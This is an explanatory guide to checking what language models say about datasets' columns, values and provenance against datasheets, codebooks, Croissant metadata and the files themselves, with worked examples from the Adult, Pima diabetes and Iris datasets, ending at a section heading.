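# Using datasheets to check what a language model says about a dataset's features, values and provenance

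## What the check is and why it needs an outside document

A datasheet check compares a language model's statements about a dataset with a document that people have written about the same dataset. The Adult Income dataset, for example, is a table of 48,842 people from US government survey data, which researchers have used since 1996 to test programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Suppose someone asks a chat model which values the "Occupation" column can take, and it lists Tech-support, Craft-repair, Exec-managerial, Priv-house-serv and ten others. That list looks plausible, but so would Clerical, Managerial, Professional and Service, and a user who has never opened the dataset cannot tell from the wording which list is correct.

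The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the dataset's page in a public archive at the University of California, Irvine, lists the fourteen permitted values. The user can check both replies against this list in a minute. The first reply is correct, but the second is invented, though plausible.

Adult is a table in which each row is one person and each column is a feature, such as age or occupation. A feature's name is the column heading, and its values are the entries underneath. Metadata are facts about the dataset as a whole, including the names of the features, the values they may take, the number of rows and the source. Provenance is the part of the metadata that covers who collected the data, when, how and from whom, and what anyone has done to them since.

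UCI's page gives the source of the Adult dataset as the "1994 Census database", which omits several steps in its provenance. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), a survey that includes a datasheet on Adult written some 25 years after the dataset's release, traces the rows to the Current Population Survey of March 1994, for which trained interviewers questioned people at home or by phone. Barry Becker, then at the computer company Silicon Graphics, extracted the records of respondents aged 17 or older who had an income above $100 and worked at least one hour a week. He and a colleague, Ronny Kohavi, then donated the result to UCI.

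A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text, its pretraining data, to predict how a passage continues. For most commercial models, nobody outside the developer can search this data, but the Adult dataset has appeared on so many websites for so long that its description and at least some of its rows are very probably included. Models also produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported, called hallucinations, and a model's confidence does not reliably identify them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly, asked them again in a different setting, and documented models hallucinating with certainty.

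### Where the idea comes from

Bordt, Nori and Caruana proposed the check in March 2024 in *Elephants Never Forget*, a paper about whether language models have memorized well-known tables. Bordt and colleagues had presented the work as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. They write in one sentence of the paper that models may give wrong answers confidently, so a tester can restrict the questions to metadata that is "easy to verify externally", and they name a datasheet, in brackets, as one way to verify it. The Occupation question comes from the same passage. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered it correctly.

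*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) defines a datasheet as a document in which a dataset's creators answer a standard set of questions about why they made it, what it contains and how they collected it. Bordt and colleagues did not test their own suggestion. They describe scoring answers about names and values against the data file, comparing the model's column names with the headings in the csv file (a plain-text table with commas between the entries) and the format of its values with the format in the data.

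The file is a good reference for names and values, perhaps the best one, but it doesn't help with provenance, because nothing in Adult's rows mentions a household survey or the year 1994. It also shows which values occur, and these can differ from the values that the dataset's makers meant to allow. The documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists the fifteen entries found in Adult's Occupation column, the first of which is a question mark. Someone with only the file has to guess what it stands for. The dataset's original notes, which the University of Toronto hosts as *The Adult dataset*, list occupation as one of three features with missing values. Fabris and colleagues count 2,809 people without a recorded occupation. If a model is asked how many occupations there are, "fourteen" and "fifteen" could therefore both be defensible answers, and a document is needed to see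 why.

Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains or as a tool for tracking provenance, so the check goes beyond the intended use of datasheets. When the file and the datasheet disagree about a fact, the file should normally take precedence.

### Two uses for the same answer

People run this check to test either accuracy, meaning whether a statement about the dataset is true, or exposure, meaning whether the dataset was in the model's training data. Mixing up these two purposes causes a good deal of confusion. Exposure may make the model's test scores on the dataset too high.

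Suppose an analyst wants to group the people in Adult by job and asks a model for the list of occupations. She needs the exact strings. One value in the file is Machine-op-inspct, without the "e" in "inspect", so a script that looks for Machine-op-inspect, the spelling in Fabris and colleagues' datasheet, would find nobody. If the model returns all fourteen values as they appear in the file, it doesn't matter to her whether it learned them in pretraining or just looked them up on the web.

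Suppose a researcher plans to show the same model rows from Adult with the income removed and measure how well it predicts the missing income. He asks the same question, with web search switched off, and gets the same fourteen correct strings. For him this is a warning, because the model has evidently already learned something about Adult. A good score might come from that knowledge and be poor evidence of the model's ability to predict.

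Contamination is the presence of test data in a model's training data. It differs from memorization, the ability to reproduce actual rows. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) stresses this difference because a model that cannot recite a single row may still know enough about a dataset to do unexpectedly well on it.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) demonstrated the effect in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They took tables in which every row has a class label, removed all the rows of one class, and gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the remaining rows as its only examples. They then asked it to classify the removed rows. A program that learns only from the examples has never seen the missing label and should score about zero. Eight conventional prediction methods scored zero. Claude recovered the original labels almost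 perfectly for two classic datasets, one of iris flowers and one of breast cancer cases, and it can only have got them from its training.

Memorization can distort scores considerably. In a longer follow-up under the same main title, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. It was right 96% of the time on the original records, but only 82% of the time after they altered a few digits that have no bearing on survival and garbled the names and identification numbers. Across the datasets that the models had memorized, small changes like these and other reformatting lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average. They did not lower it on datasets with no sign of memorization. Even so, testers often don't check for contamination. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers that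 rely on public tables and found no analysis of contamination in any of them.

Questions about metadata are an easy place to start, and some researchers already use them for this purpose. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a few sample rows from a heart disease dataset and asked for the column names. The model returned exact names such as ST_Slope and RestingECG, which the paper took as a sign of memorization. The names alone don't support that conclusion, because a model could learn them from a published description of the dataset without seeing any rows.

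A wrong answer also means different things in the two uses. It sends the analyst back to the documentation, but it gives the researcher only weak evidence that the model has not seen the dataset, because a model may hold information that a given question fails to draw out. Bordt and colleagues found this with a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4 replied that it did not know the column names because it had never seen the data, but it listed them when given a better prompt. Silvestri and colleagues say that even their more sensitive test can show contamination but never its absence.

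### What "externally verifiable" requires

Bordt and colleagues do not define "externally", although the check depends heavily on what it means. For this check, a fact about a dataset is externally verifiable when it has a source that is independent of the model, specific enough to contradict a wrong answer, and based on a fixed version of the data.

A source is independent if its content did not come from the model under test. This rules out asking the model a second time, and it also rules out dataset descriptions that somebody generated with the model, which are becoming more common. *Less Is More* (2026) studies how well language models write such descriptions when publishers supply more or less context, and starts from the premise that many publishers would like to supply only a title. A description generated from a title contains whatever the model already associates with that title.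 If the association is wrong, the description repeats the error and the check reports a match.

Giving the model real source files helps only in part. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested a tool that writes model cards, the equivalent of datasheets for machine-learning models, from the files in a project's repository. Of the cards, 54% were factually correct throughout. The paper attributed about 23% of the incorrect information to hallucination, in which the tool filled a gap with a plausible detail that the files did not support. These are the worst errors for a checker, because the same model is likely to rate the same detail as plausible when questioned about it later.

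A document can serve as an independent check even if the model has already seen it. A model may well have seen UCI's page on Adult during pretraining, but the page is still a sound authority on the dataset because its content did not come from the model. This overlap does matter to the researcher asking about exposure, who cannot tell from fourteen correct occupations whether the model learned them from the page or from the data.

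The source must also be specific. It is independent and true to describe Adult as demographic and economic information about American workers, but almost no answer could conflict with that description. An answer of "Clerical" or "Managerial" does conflict with UCI's list of values. *Do You Really Need Public Data* (2025) shows why exact wording matters. Its experiments gave several models the column headings and first rows of a dataset and asked for the dataset's name. All the models recognised data from the American Community Survey, a very widely used source. For an obscure survey of people who work in publishing, they offered names such as "publishing-industry-diversity-survey". This describes the dataset quite well, but the column headings were the survey questions themselves, so the models could work out the topic from them. The answer has to be compared with the dataset's actual title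 to show that it was a guess.

The model's statements also need to be specific enough to check. *Faithful or Findable* (2026), which evaluates metadata written by language models, splits each text into single claims, sorts them into kinds such as provenance, time and content, and judges each one separately against the evidence. The same method works for a chat reply. "Adult holds 48,842 people from the 1994 census, in fourteen occupations" contains at least three claims. The numbers of people and occupations match UCI's page. The claim about the census follows that page's loose wording, but Fabris and colleagues' datasheet corrects it, because the data come from a survey by the Census Bureau, not a census.

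The remaining condition, a fixed version, is the easiest to overlook. The notes at Toronto include a warning beside the date of receipt that "databases may change over time without name change!" Copies of Adult do differ. UCI's page calls two of the features sex and education-num, while the prompts that Bordt and colleagues used have Gender and EducationNum, so "sex" is the correct name in only one of these copies. Hahsler prepared another copy for association mining, a search for values that tend to occur together. It drops fnlwgt and education-num and groups age into four bands (Young, Middle-aged, Senior and Old). A model asked which values age can take should therefore give whole numbers for UCI's file and the four band names for Hahsler's.

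Even a dataset's name is unreliable. Adult is also called "Census Income", and UCI has a separate entry with that title, Kohavi's *Census Income* (1996), which has its own identifier. Gebru and colleagues ask that every updated version of a dataset come with an updated datasheet, but nobody can enforce this on people who copy a file, rename a column and upload the result elsewhere. If the question, the document and the file don't all refer to the same copy, a mismatch may mean that the model is wrong, or only that the document describes a different table.

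## What datasheets and similar documents record

A document can settle a claim only if it contains the relevant fact, and the documents that come with datasets differ a good deal in what they record. The datasheet, which Bordt and colleagues suggested as a reference, covers provenance in detail but may not include any column names.

### The purpose of a datasheet

Gebru and colleagues borrowed the name from the electronics industry, where even a simple component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended use. They wanted writing a datasheet to make a dataset's creators reflect on how they collect, distribute and maintain the data and on the harm it might do, and they wanted the finished document to help other people choose data that suits their task. Exact column headings hardly matter for these purposes. Somebody deciding whether the Adult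 dataset suits her project needs to know that it describes working Americans in 1994, but not that one heading reads "marital-status" with a hyphen.

Timnit Gebru and her colleagues developed the questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" over about two years. They tested them on two existing datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews, then sent them to product teams at two large American technology companies and had lawyers review them. After working with the product teams, they reworded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. Fuller answers are more useful for checking a model's claims about a dataset, because "yes, we cleaned the data" would conflict with almost no claim a model could make.

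Gebru and colleagues also insist that nobody should automate the writing of a datasheet, since automation would remove the reflection that they wanted the process to encourage. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, a review of research on machine learning documentation, acknowledges that fully automated documents often contain errors and biases but argues that a poor document is better than none. That may be right for a user who would otherwise have nothing to read, but it is less convincing when the document is used to check a language model, since a document that a language model wrote may not be an independent source.

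### The seven groups of questions

The final version, from 2021, has fifty questions in seven groups, and each group ends with an invitation to add other comments. As an example, Gebru and colleagues filled in a datasheet for the film reviews, which Bo Pang and Lillian Lee compiled for research on predicting whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion.

Three questions on motivation cover why the dataset was made, who made it and who funded it. The answers can confirm or refute a claim about who is responsible for the data. If a model attributes the film reviews to Stanford University, the datasheet by Gebru and colleagues shows that this is wrong, since it lists Pang and Lee at Cornell University as the creators and names five funding sources, including the National Science Foundation.

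Composition is the largest group, with fifteen questions, and a reader would expect to find the columns here. Several of the answers are easy to compare with a model's claims, including the number of instances (rows, in a table), the label that a program should learn to predict, any missing information, and the recommended split into training and test data. For the Adult dataset, the notes hosted by the University of Toronto list 32,561 rows for training and 16,281 for testing, or 45,222 in all after rows with unknown values are removed. If a model gives 32,561 as the size of Adult, that figure covers only the training rows, and a full answer about splits would reveal the mistake.

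Only one question comes close to asking about columns. It asks whether each instance consists of raw data or features, and requests a description. No question asks for column names, types, units or permitted values. For the Adult dataset, "fourteen features describing a person's background, education and work" would be a proper answer, but it couldn't show that a model was wrong to call the occupation column "job". The gap may exist because Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions on two datasets, one of photographs and one of film reviews, and neither kind of data naturally comes as a table with many columns.

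Answers to other questions may still include some values. The datasheet for the film reviews describes the label, including its two values, +1 for positive and −1 for negative. For data about people, one question asks which subpopulations the dataset identifies, by age or gender for instance, and how. An answer for Adult would probably name the categories in its race and sex columns. Creators can also add a list of columns. In the template that Microsoft hosts, Gebru and colleagues call the questions a starting point and expect creators to add, revise or remove some. A datasheet may therefore contain every column name, but a checker cannot count on it.

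Datasheets cover provenance in far more detail. Eleven questions on the collection process cover how the creators acquired the data, what instruments or software they used, how they drew the sample, who did the work and what those people were paid, when the data were collected, and whether there was an ethical review. If the data concern people, the questions also cover notification and consent. The film reviews came from the newsgroup rec.arts.movies.reviews (an early kind of internet discussion board), through an archive on the film site IMDb. A claim that IMDb's users wrote them for the site is therefore plausible but false.

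The datasheet lists the answers to four of the eleven questions as unknown. These questions cover the collection mechanism, the people involved, the period and the ethical review. Gebru and colleagues had not made the dataset and could not find the answers in its documentation, even though they had chosen it largely because that documentation was exemplary. If a model claims that students gathered the reviews in 2001, a reader cannot confirm or refute the claim from this datasheet. Gebru and colleagues note that even a dataset's creators may be unable to answer every question, and they recommend a partial datasheet over none.

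The three questions on preprocessing, cleaning and labeling are useful for checking a dataset's values. In the film reviews, the labels came from a program that searched each text for a star rating. On a five-star scale, four stars or more counted as positive and two or fewer as negative. On a four-star scale, the cut-offs were three or more and one or fewer. The creators discarded the reviews in between. If a model says that volunteers read and labeled the reviews, that claim is false. The main question also covers how values were bucketed and how missing values were treated. A datasheet for Hahsler's copy of Adult should therefore report the four age bands here, although a column list would be the more obvious place to look.

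Five questions about uses cover the tasks people have tried with the dataset and the tasks they should avoid. These questions seldom concern its features or provenance.

Answers to the six questions on distribution can settle claims about licences, release dates and identifiers. Pang and Lee first released the reviews in 2002 without a licence or a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication or dataset), and asked only that users cite their paper. The UCI Machine Learning Repository gives the Adult dataset a DOI and a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence.

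The seven questions on maintenance cover who hosts the data, how users learn of corrections, and whether older versions remain available. They help a checker who needs to know which version a claim refers to. The film review dataset went through versions 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and grew from 1,400 reviews in the 1.x versions to 2,000 in version 2.0, so a model could give either figure and be right about some version.

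### Documents that list the columns

A codebook, or data dictionary, fills the gap by listing a dataset's columns with the meaning, type, unit and permitted values of each. The film reviews have a short codebook, *Movie reviews with polarity from Pang and Lee (2004)*, in quanteda.textmodels, a package for the statistical language R. It lists three columns: "sentiment", which is pos or neg; "id1", which gives a review's position in the collection; and "id2", which holds a random number. None of these names appears in the datasheet, where the label is +1 or −1.

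The codebook is weaker than the datasheet on provenance. It describes the reviews as "manually classified", whereas the datasheet, which draws on Pang and Lee's own notes, explains the automatic search for star ratings. The codebook does help check a date, though. The datasheet dates version 2.0 to 2014, but the R package links the same 2,000 reviews to a 2004 paper, so the datasheet's year is probably a typo.

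UCI's page on Adult also has a codebook, a table with columns for each variable's name, role, type, demographic category, description, units and missing values. It covers names and permitted values well but meanings poorly. Its entry for fnlwgt gives only the type, "Integer", and the fact that no values are missing. If a model explains that fnlwgt stands for "final weight", an estimate of how many people in the population a row represents, this is correct, but readers cannot confirm it from the table. The table also doesn't explain which jobs fall under Prof-specialty or Other-service.

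Column meanings matter because two columns can look alike but differ in ways that nobody could discover from their entries. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), the page for another dataset with a similar name, notes that its income label comes from total personal income, whereas Adult's comes from adjusted gross income, a figure from the tax system.

Software cannot supply the meanings of columns just by reading the file. YData makes a tool that generates a statistical profile of any table. In *Dataset statistics*, its sample profile of the Adult dataset, every column has its correct name, but no person filled in the descriptions, so age is described as "definition 0" and occupation as "definition 6".

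A dataset card is a shorter description on a dataset's page at a hosting site such as Hugging Face. It usually opens with a header of standard machine-readable fields, followed by free text. One Hugging Face card presents Adult as a dataset from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Its header gives the language, some tags, the licence as "cc", and the size as between 10,000 and 100,000 rows. That range is correct, but a model's row count could be wrong by tens of thousands and still fall within it. The card also lists four configurations, or alternative versions of the table. One omits race, and another is a dictionary that shows the original values of features the uploader had converted to codes. A checker would have to open that dictionary to find out what a code means.

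Gebru and colleagues use the term "data card" for a lightweight datasheet that Google researchers released with Open Images, a collection of pictures. In an early version of their paper, they give it as an example of adapting datasheets to an organisation's own workflow by documenting less. A data card's contents therefore depend on what the organisation chose to keep, and it is no more likely than a full datasheet to list columns.

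### How Croissant describes a column

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, so a program can look up a column name directly, without a person having to search through prose. It comes from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. *Croissant* (2024) introduced it as an extension of schema.org, the vocabulary that many websites use to describe their content to search engines. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) dates the current version, 1.1, to 29 January 2026.

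Croissant has no fixed word for "column". It uses "field", which for a table means the same thing. For a copy of Adult in a csv file with headings, the description of the occupation column could look like this:

```json
{
  "@type": "cr:Field",
  "@id": "people/occupation",
  "description": "Kind of work the person does",
  "dataType": "sc:Text",
  "source": {
    "fileObject": { "@id": "adult-csv" },
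    "extract": { "column": "occupation" }
  },
  "references": { "@id": "occupations/name" }
}
```

The "@id" line is the field's label within the Croissant file, and "dataType" gives the type of its entries, here text. The "source" part identifies the data file and the column's heading in it. That heading is the one to check a name against, because the label may differ from it. In one of the specification's examples, the label is user_id but the heading is userId, so a checker who read only the label would mark the correct answer wrong.

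The "references" line points to a separate list, called an enumeration, which would hold the fourteen permitted occupations. An enumeration can also explain codes. In the specification's example, 0 stands for male and 1 for female, so a reader could easily refute a model's claim that the codes mean something else. Enumerations and the description are optional, and the specification still classes its features for categorical data as experimental.

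For the dataset as a whole, Croissant requires a name, a description, a licence, a web address, a creator and a publication date. It recommends a version number and, for datasets with versions, strongly recommends a checksum for each file. A checksum is a string of characters computed from the file's contents that changes if anything in the file changes. A checker can use it to confirm in seconds whether the file on her computer is the one described, which no datasheet question makes possible.

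Version 1.1 also gives guidance on recording provenance in a standard vocabulary, PROV-O. Metadata can now link a dataset, a file or a single record to its source data, the processing steps and the people or software responsible (MLCommons, 2026). A Croissant file for Adult could link the table to the Current Population Survey and to Becker's extraction. These links are optional, and they would not by themselves show how interviewers reached people or what the interviewers told them.

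MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets that carry Croissant metadata, and the hosting sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML embed it in their pages. OpenML's *metadata definition* states that users can download every dataset there in this format. NeurIPS appears to be the only conference that requires Croissant. It recommended the format for its datasets track in 2024 and made it compulsory in 2025. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) brings the requirement closer to a datasheet by also requiring "Responsible AI" metadata in the same file, covering how the creators made the dataset and what its limitations are.

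Even a NeurIPS submission may lack column names. The NeurIPS *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* allows authors to provide only metadata for the whole dataset and a description of its files if the metadata format cannot handle their file types.

The reliability of each part of a Croissant file depends on where that part came from. Hosting sites generate most of the structure automatically after an upload, and Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) found in *Croissant Baker* that these files sometimes record a date with a time as a plain date, or a numeric identifier as text. They tested their own tool, which reads the data on the user's computer, on 55 Open Targets datasets whose producers had published their own Croissant files. The tool recovered all 819 field names, but its types matched the producers' for only 798, even when different kinds of number counted as a match. Field names in such files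 are therefore very good evidence, while types are slightly weaker evidence.

The descriptive parts of a datasheet need more caution. Al Attrach and colleagues keep them separate from anything their software infers and leave them to human review. Other tools let an AI assistant help write the description and intended use, and that text may not be independent of the model being tested.

The table sets out what a reader can expect from each kind of document. Individual documents may contain more or less.

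| Document | Column names | Permitted values | Meaning of codes | Collection | Licence | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | No question asks for them | Only by chance, e.g. for the label | No specific question | Eleven questions | Yes | Yes, with errata and older versions |
| Codebook | Yes | Usually | Usually, but not for every column | Little or nothing | Seldom | Sometimes |
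| Dataset card | Varies | Varies | Varies | Often one line | Usually, in the header | Varies |
| Data card | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Some | Likely | Varies |
| Croissant file | Yes, if it describes fields | Optional | Optional | Optional links to sources | Required | Recommended, with checksums |

### Three claims about Adult

A reader would need two documents to check a model's claims that the Adult dataset has an "hours-per-week" column, that its occupation column has fourteen categories, and that its data come from the 1994 US census.

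UCI's codebook for Adult lists the column as "hours-per-week", with hyphens, and describes it as continuous. This entry is in the complete listing further down the page. The table at first displays only ten of the fifteen variables (fourteen features plus income), and weekly hours are not among them. The claim is correct for this copy, but a checker should make sure that it is the right copy, since OpenML notes that its first version of Adult is not the original UCI dataset and that some features are in discrete bands.

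The same page gives the number of occupations as fourteen. It also marks the dataset as having missing values, which explains why the file has a question mark as a fifteenth entry. A datasheet would be a poor place to look for the number of occupations, but the answer to its question about missing information could explain the question mark.

UCI's loose wording on the census claim is misleading, and the notes at Toronto repeat it because they are a copy of UCI's. A checker who consulted both would see that they agree and mark the claim correct, but the second document adds no evidence. The United States holds a census every ten years, with one in 1990 and the next in 2000, so there was none in 1994. The datasheet by Fabris and colleagues settles the matter by tracing the rows to the Current Population Survey, so a model is right to name the Census Bureau as the source but wrong to name the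 census.

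## Building the reference record

UCI's codebook, a datasheet and a CSV file for the same dataset can disagree, so a checker has to decide which to trust for each fact. It is best to make these decisions before questioning the model and to write them down in a reference record, a dated list of checkable facts about one version of a dataset, each with its source. A checker who waits until she has the model's answer will be tempted to look for a copy of the dataset that agrees with it, and for a popular dataset she will usually find one.

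The procedure has six steps:

1. Find the earliest source of the data and the copy that people actually use.
2. Fix the version by date, identifier and file checksum.
3. Write each fact as a single statement with its source.
4. Compare each statement with the file.
5. List the other names and spellings that real copies use.
6. Mark what no source settles.

The main example is a table of data on 768 women of Pima heritage who lived near Phoenix, Arizona. Each row holds eight measurements and the result of a diabetes test. Bordt and colleagues call the table "OpenML Diabetes" and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could give its column names. Those names differ from the ones on the OpenML page the paper links to.

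### The origin and the copy in use

The earliest source matters because later pages mostly copy from it, and copying can add mistakes. For instance, the University of Toronto's notes on Adult begin with a statement that they are a replica of the notes for abalone, a different dataset. The copy in use matters because it is the one the analyst has, and its column names are probably the ones that appeared most often in the model's training data.

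The US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases owned the diabetes data. Vincent Sigillito of Johns Hopkins University donated a selection to UCI's repository, which received it on 9 May 1990. OpenML's *diabetes* (2014), the page that Bordt and colleagues link, reproduces the notes that came with the donation, as does Georgetown University's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*. According to R Documentation's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, the manual page for a copy in the R package mlbench, the data no longer seem to be available from UCI. A checker therefore has to work from copies of the notes, and agreement between copies shows only that people copied the notes faithfully.

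The column names help identify which copy of the dataset Bordt and colleagues used. In the prompts they print, the columns are Pregnancies, Glucose, BloodPressure, SkinThickness, Insulin, BMI, DiabetesPedigreeFunction, Age and Outcome. On the OpenML page they are preg, plas, pres, skin, insu, mass, pedi, age and class. Bordt and colleagues report that a model either listed the names exactly as they appeared in the csv file or gave a completely different answer, so their csv file must have had the long names. OpenML's file is in ARFF, a text format that declares each column before the data, rather than csv.

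Bordt and colleagues most likely used a copy from Kaggle. OpenML's *diabetes*, the machine-readable form of the same entry, links to a Kaggle copy. R Documentation's *diabetes*, which describes the copy in another R package, VIM, lists Kaggle as the source and uses the column names BMI, DiabetesPedigreeFunction and Outcome. Bordt and colleagues link only OpenML for this dataset, so this is an inference.

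Suppose a checker uses only the OpenML page and asks a model for the column names, and the model replies with the nine long names. An exact string comparison finds no matches, and one that ignores capital letters finds only "age". She would record at least eight errors out of nine and might well conclude that the model had invented the names, when it had correctly given the headings of a widely copied version. A careful reader could still match the names to the columns, because the notes on the page explain the columns by number and the second is "plasma glucose concentration", but a script that compares headings could not.

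### Fixing the version

The name "diabetes" also belongs to an unrelated table in scikit-learn, a Python library. Bordt and colleagues tested that table separately and note that it exists in another version too. They marked the result of testing whether the models knew its values as ambiguous, because the models may have answered with standardized values, which are on a different scale.

An identifier solves most of this problem. OpenML's entry for the Pima diabetes data is dataset 37, version 1, which Jan van Rijn uploaded on 6 April 2014. The site also has *pima* (2017), a deactivated duplicate of dataset 37 with new headings, and *Pima-Indians-Diabetes-Dataset* (2022), a copy that its uploader preprocessed. UCI numbers its datasets too, with Adult as 2 and the separate entry for Census Income as 20.

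The documents need dates as much as the data do. The consultancy Win-Vector has kept a copy of UCI's old diabetes page in its course notes. According to an update on that page, it had described the dataset as having no missing values until 28 February 2011. Only the description had changed, not the rows. Models that learned about the dataset from the earlier and later versions would give different answers about missing values, and both could cite UCI.

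An entry number does not show which file is on the checker's computer, so the record needs the checksum too. If no Croissant description supplies one, a program such as sha256sum can compute it. A matching checksum shows that the checker has the same file, but a different one doesn't necessarily mean the data differ, because saving the ARFF file as CSV changes the checksum even if every value stays the same.

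For that reason the record should also include the number of rows, the number of columns and all the column headings. Many altered copies can be identified from these details. UCI's Adult has 48,842 rows, but one OpenML copy has 48,790 because its uploader dropped 52 duplicates. That copy has 2,805 people without an occupation, while Fabris and colleagues count 2,809. Another OpenML copy has 32,561 rows. According to its description, it differs from UCI's version only in leaving out the test data, but it also has an extra column of row identifiers and stray colons in headings such as "fnlwgt:".

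### One fact to a line

Each line of the record should hold one fact, because an answer can be right about only part of a longer statement. For example, according to the donation notes, all the patients in the diabetes table are women, at least 21 years old and of Pima heritage, which takes three lines to record. The youngest patient in the file is 21, which confirms the age limit, but the file has no column for sex or heritage, so the notes are the only source for those two lines.

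Questions about people also need to be precise. OpenML's machine-readable entry names Peter D. Turney as the dataset's creator, while the description in the same entry names Sigillito as author and the Institute as original owner. Turney may be listed because he donated cost data that UCI offered along with the patient records, according to Win-Vector's copy of UCI's page. "Who created the dataset?" therefore has three defensible answers, so a better question is "Who donated the patient records to UCI?", which has only one.

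Each line also needs the place where the checker found the fact. "UCI" is not enough for Adult's date, because the UCI Machine Learning Repository gives 30 April 1996 as the date of donation and Toronto's copy of the notes gives 19 May 1996 as the date of receipt. Both may be true. Recording only "1996" avoids the problem, and the month is rarely worth asking about.

### Whether the file or the document takes precedence

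The next step is to open the file. A few lines of Python, using the pandas library, are enough for a table such as the diabetes data:

```python
import pandas as pd
t = pd.read_csv("diabetes.csv")
print(t.shape, list(t.columns))   # size, headings, order
print(t.min(), t.max())           # lowest and highest values
print(t.isna().sum())             # empty cells
print((t == 0).sum())             # zeros
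```

The file takes precedence on the spelling of names and values, the order of the columns and the values that occur, because any description of these is second-hand. OpenML's web page shows the class column first, but the machine-readable entry gives it position 8, counting from 0, so it is the last of the nine. Spelling errors can also be invisible on a web page. In the Adult rows that Bordt and colleagues print in their follow-up paper, every text value begins with a space, as in " State-gov", although the numbers do not. An exact-match search for "State-gov" would miss every " State-gov" value.

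The document takes precedence on units, meanings, and allowed values that don't occur in the file. Insulin in the diabetes file runs from 0 to 846, and only the notes give the unit, mu U/ml (millionths of a unit per millilitre). The notes also explain that 1 in the last column means a positive test. Ages in the file run from 21 to 81, while the notes set a lower limit of 21 and no upper limit. A model that gives the age range as 21 to 81 has described the file correctly. If it adds that the study excluded women over 81, that claim is consistent with the file but has no support in the notes.

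The rule that the file normally prevails in a conflict holds only for questions about that file. The Iris dataset shows why this limit matters. It holds measurements of 150 flowers, which the botanist Edgar Anderson collected and the statistician R. A. Fisher first published in 1936. Bezdek, Keller and colleagues (1999), in *Will the Real Iris Data Please Stand Up?*, downloaded UCI's copy in September 1998 and found errors in two rows:

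| Row | Fisher's table | UCI's file |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, 0.2 | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, 0.1 |
| 38 | 4.9, 3.6, 1.4, 0.1 | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, 0.1 |

Bezdek and colleagues trusted that the UCI Machine Learning Repository would correct its *Iris* file. Instead, UCI provides a note that the data differ from Fisher's article in the fourth feature of row 35 and the second and third features of row 38, which are exactly the errors in the table. A Hugging Face copy, which came from UCI through Kaggle, repeats the note.

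If a model gives 0.2 as the last measurement in row 35 of Iris, its answer matches Fisher's data but not UCI's file. The record needs a line for each version, and each question has to specify the version. The errors in UCI's file also make rows 35 and 38 identical, so the number of duplicate rows depends on the copy. Bezdek and colleagues also found a textbook that gives the third measurement of row 90 as 5 instead of 4, and papers that used the data after multiplying every value by ten. They advised comparing one's own copy with Fisher's paper. That takes an hour for a table of 150 rows, but nobody could do it by hand for Adult.

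### Aliases

An alias is another name or spelling that counts as correct. The safest rule is to admit only those that a real copy uses. "Blood_sugar" would be a sensible name for the glucose column, but unless the checker finds a copy with that heading, it doesn't belong in the list, because a model could produce it by guessing. For the diabetes data, four sets of headings cover the copies at OpenML, those with Kaggle's headings and the one in mlbench:

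| Meaning | OpenML, dataset 37 | Kaggle headings | mlbench | OpenML, 2017 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pregnancies | preg | Pregnancies | pregnant | Pregnant |
| Plasma glucose | plas | Glucose | glucose | plasma_glucose |
| Diastolic blood pressure | pres | BloodPressure | pressure | Diastolic_blood_pressure |
| Skin fold at the triceps | skin | SkinThickness | triceps | Triceps_skin_fold_thickness |
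| Insulin after two hours | insu | Insulin | insulin | 2-Hour_serum_insulin |
| Body mass index | mass | BMI | mass | Body_mass_index |
| Diabetes pedigree function | pedi | DiabetesPedigreeFunction | pedigree | Diabetes_pedigree_function |
| Age | age | Age | age | Age |
| Test result | class | Outcome | diabetes | class |

Another OpenML copy lists the headings in the Kaggle column, with their meanings, so someone who searches OpenML for the dataset could find either set of headings.

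It helps to keep the names grouped by copy, as in the table, rather than pooling them. If a model answers "preg, Glucose, triceps, Body_mass_index", all four headings are genuine, but no file in the table has that combination. The matching rules determine how much credit such an answer gets. Because the analyst needs her script to run, she can use only the names from the column that describes her own file.

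Values can also go by different names. The donation notes use 0 or 1 for the test result. OpenML changed these to tested_negative and tested_positive, and recorded the change at the end of its description. VIM's copy uses "yes" or "no".

The Adult dataset's column headings show how easily a paper's data can differ from the documentation it cites. Bordt and colleagues use "Gender", but the Toronto notes they link use "sex", as do UCI and a Hugging Face copy. Their "Gender" probably comes from a csv file on Kaggle that they also link. Silvestri and colleagues cite UCI's dataset, but their example questions use "gender" and "educational-num". The second heading is "education-num" at UCI, "education.num" in the Hugging Face copy and "education_num" in the deduplicated OpenML copy.

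A matching rule that ignores hyphens and capitals would still reject "gender" as a name for Adult's "sex" column, because it is a different word. So the record for Adult should list "gender" and "Gender" as aliases and note which copies of the dataset use them. It should list "job" as an alias for "occupation" only if someone finds a copy that uses it.

### What no source settles

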